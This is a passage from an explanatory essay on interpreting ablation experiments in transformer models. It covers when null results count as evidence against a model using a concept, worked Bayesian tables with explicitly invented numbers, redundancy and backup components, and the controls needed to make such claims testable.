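Khemais observed something similar in small transformers trained to look up a value by its key. Some queries contained the key in plain form, and others contained a scrambled key that the network had to decode. In one network, removing a single attention head made 93 percent of plain queries fail, because the network decoded keys that needed no decoding. It still answered 96 percent of scrambled queries correctly. When Khemais also removed the MLP in the same layer, the network treated scrambled keys as plain and failed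 on 98 percent of them, but it answered nearly all plain queries correctly. A test using only plain queries would therefore have shown a large effect from removing the head and almost no effect from removing both components.

In another of these networks, patching the output of the first MLP changed the answer in 85 percent of 20 test pairs, but ablating the weights that produce that output left 57 percent of answers correct. The ablation clearly did damage, so it had a weaker effect than patching rather than no effect.

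The theory assumes that removing one carrier leaves the others unchanged, but in a real transformer, removing a head changes the output of the MLP after it. Khemais measured the size of this interaction as the largest gap, in logits, between the theory's prediction and the edited network's actual score. In the first 14 ablations, the theory predicted the network's answers well whenever the gap was below about 6.8 and poorly whenever it was above about 10, with no cases in between. Khemais then applied this threshold unchanged to all 39 possible ablations of the carriers. Nine broke the rule and seven fell in the range that had been empty, so Khemais withdrew the threshold. The theory's predictions were still generally worse where the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83), but there is no known cutoff below which a researcher can safely add up the effects of separate ablations.

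### How far a null result should change one's belief

A null result is evidence against use only to the extent that it is less likely when the model uses the concept than when it doesn't. Bayes' theorem turns this into a calculation:

belief after a null = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × n)

Here p is the prior probability that the model uses the concept, m is the probability of a null result if it does (the test's miss rate), and n is the probability of a null result if it doesn't. All the numbers that follow are invented. We set p to 0.7 and n to 0.95, so ablating an unused concept still does visible damage 5 percent of the time.

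| Miss rate | Belief after a null | Belief after a drop |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.98 |

If the ablation test has a miss rate of 60 percent, a null result lowers the probability that the model uses the direction only from 0.70 to 0.60, while a drop in performance raises it to 0.95. A weak test can therefore provide strong evidence for the claim but only weak evidence against it. With a miss rate of 10 percent, a null result lowers the probability to 0.20, and most people would give up the claim.

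Repeating a weak test helps only if the repetitions can fail for different reasons. Five independent null results, each with a miss rate of 60 percent, would lower the claim's probability to 0.19, about as far as one good test would. But if all five miss because the same backup takes over each time, the probability stays at 0.60 after the first. The methods in *The Pain Axis*, for instance, all faced the same floor, so they could all fail for the same reason.

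The miss rate also depends on the claim. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the behaviour depends on one particular direction, a 30% chance that the model uses the concept but can do without this direction, and a 30% chance that it doesn't use the concept. Suppose also that the chance of a null result is 10% in the first case and 95% in the other two. After a null result, the probability that the behaviour depends on this direction falls from 40% to 7%, but the probability that the model uses the concept at all falls only from 70% to 53%. The null result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the behaviour depends on this direction, but only weak evidence against the claim that the model uses the concept.

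### What makes a null result informative

A researcher can't usually calculate the miss rate, but can remove the known reasons for a miss.

The behaviour has to be present before the ablation. Otherwise a null result is certain whether or not the model uses the concept, and the probability stays at 0.70. The measure also has to detect partial loss. Neural networks tend to lose performance gradually when damaged, which Millière and Buckner call graceful degradation, so counting changed answers may miss a loss that a change in logits would show. Khemais's reversal is a reason to test inputs with and without the concept and report the results separately.

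The refit check comes next, because a null result means little if the concept is still available to the next layer. In 58 of Jiang's 60 models, a new probe was almost as accurate after a single deletion as before. The new probe should be trained on the vectors that later layers receive. In the galaxy model, that would have meant using the vectors for single tokens instead of their average. If the claim covers nonlinear forms of the concept, the researcher also has to try nonlinear probes.

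Later layers may still recover the concept even if the ablation passes the refit check at one layer. The researcher can train new probes at each later layer to check for this, or continue the ablation through the final layer.

Other components may also have taken over, so a convincing null result should hold when they are removed too. The researcher can use Gong and colleagues' method to find candidates, then freeze or ablate them while ablating the main heads. Freezing doesn't remove copies that were already active.

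Matched random controls become more important as a researcher removes more. They also help show whether a null result can be interpreted. After the largest random deletion in BERT, for example, word accuracy was already so low that removing a concept could hardly reduce it further. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* uses a stricter control than a random direction of equal length. It changes each channel by as much as the real ablation does but flips signs, which breaks the link to what the block computed. Harding adds, and Yetman agrees, that probes for other concepts should give nearly the same predictions after the edit as before.

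Finally, the researcher needs a positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist and the method should find it. In the galaxy model, the loss from zeroing another head in the same block served this purpose. A series of positive controls can give a rough estimate of the miss rate. A method that detects 18 of 20 concepts a model is known to use misses about 10 percent. Deleting a single direction does badly on such controls, because it missed the quantities that Jiang's models must use for parity and permutations.

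This estimate applies to the concept of interest only if that concept resembles the known ones. A method might find 18 of 20 concepts that each have a single carrier and still miss most concepts that have three. Models with built-in redundancy, as Mueller proposes, would provide positive controls for concepts with several carriers.

### Whether redundancy can excuse every null result

These conditions seem to make it easy to keep believing that the model uses the concept. If removing one direction has no effect, the model may have a second copy, and if removing both has no effect, it may have a third. Leavitt and Morcos (*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, 2020) argue that work on neural networks relies too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. By their standard, a claim that is compatible with every possible null result is not a scientific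 claim about the model.

Ablations cannot refute the claim that a model uses a concept somewhere, in some form, because no set of them can cover every direction, layer, format and task. To make the claim testable, a researcher has to specify which representations of the concept the model uses and what should happen when they are removed.

Leavitt and Morcos use an example from image recognition to show how to make a hypothesis testable. No result could refute their weakest hypothesis, that neurons selective for a feature are the foundation of a network's function. Their strongest hypothesis makes two competing predictions. If the network relies on single neurons, ablating those that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. If it relies more on directions spread across many neurons, deleting such a direction should reduce accuracy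 more than ablating single neurons does. A null result from ablating the neurons supports the second prediction, which deleting the direction could then refute.

Redundancy can be treated the same way. It predicts that removing the copies together will do more damage than the separate removals suggest, and that removing random sets of the same size won't. The next table continues the invented example with three possibilities. After the null result on one direction, the researcher ablates all the supposed copies together. This has a 10 percent chance of a null result if the model uses the concept, and a 95 percent chance if it doesn't.

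| Possibility | At first | After the single null | After a joint null | After a joint drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour depends on this direction | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| The model uses the concept but can do without this direction | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| The model doesn't use the concept | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.05 |

After the single null result, the probability that the model uses the concept is close to 0.5. If the joint ablation also has no effect, that probability falls to 0.11. If it causes a drop, the probability rises to 0.95, but this figure depends on the matched control. If ablating random sets of the same size did similar damage half the time, a drop would raise the probability only to 0.67.

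Millière and Buckner discuss the same problem in linguistics. Linguists often explain a speaker's errors by limits on memory or attention rather than a lack of grammatical knowledge. Without independent evidence, such explanations only protect a theory from results that contradict it. For an ablation, that evidence could be a new probe that can still detect the concept, a backup head whose contribution grows, or damage from a joint removal. Leavitt and Morcos cite evidence from joint removal. Ablating neurons one at a time suggested that highly selective neurons were no more important than others, but a later study that removed many together found that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

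A search for redundancy can also find almost none. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the circuits that four models use to handle animacy, the difference between living and non-living things. To look for backups, it removes each circuit's connections and repeats the automated search on what is left. The search recovers almost nothing in any of the four models. It could still have missed a backup that shows up only with a different kind of text or outcome measure, or one spread over a very large number of connections. But anyone who proposes such a backup now has to say where it is and how to find it.

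Leavitt and Morcos identify a limit that applies even to the best joint ablation. Ablating a neuron in a trained network tests a network that learned with that neuron present, so it can't show whether a network needed to learn such neurons in the first place. To test this, they trained image networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class, and found that the networks largely didn't need them. An ablation result therefore applies to one trained model, and a similar model may achieve the same behaviour differently.

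### What a redundant representation explains

Suppose the joint ablation does break the behaviour, so two carriers of the concept are each enough on their own. Yetman argues that both explain the behaviour, even though the model would have behaved the same if only one were removed. If a grease fire and a lightning strike set a house alight at the same time, both help burn it down, even though either would have been enough. Likewise, if a beaver builds its dam both because it hears running water and because it copies other beavers, the two causes are the explanation for the dam.

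According to Yetman, an activation represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the activation plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. An activation can meet the last condition even if the behaviour would survive without it. Yetman also points out that interventions are hard to interpret outside language models too. Neuroscientists have the same trouble when they disrupt a brain area with magnetic pulses, and they don't conclude that interventions are useless.

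Yetman's test for overdetermination is incomplete. It runs the model several times on the same input, removing one candidate cause each time. If the house burns down without the grease fire and also without the lightning, Yetman concludes that the burning was overdetermined. But the same two results would follow if an arsonist had burned the house down and neither the grease fire nor the lightning had contributed. Only removing the grease fire and the lightning together can distinguish these cases.

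The argument also applies only when both carriers are active in the intact model, as with the two GPT-2 heads in layer 9 that already copy the name alongside the name movers. A backup that stays inactive until something else fails plays no part in the model's normal answer, so it explains only why the answer survives the ablation. A copy that no later layer reads explains neither the normal answer nor its survival, however well a probe can read it.
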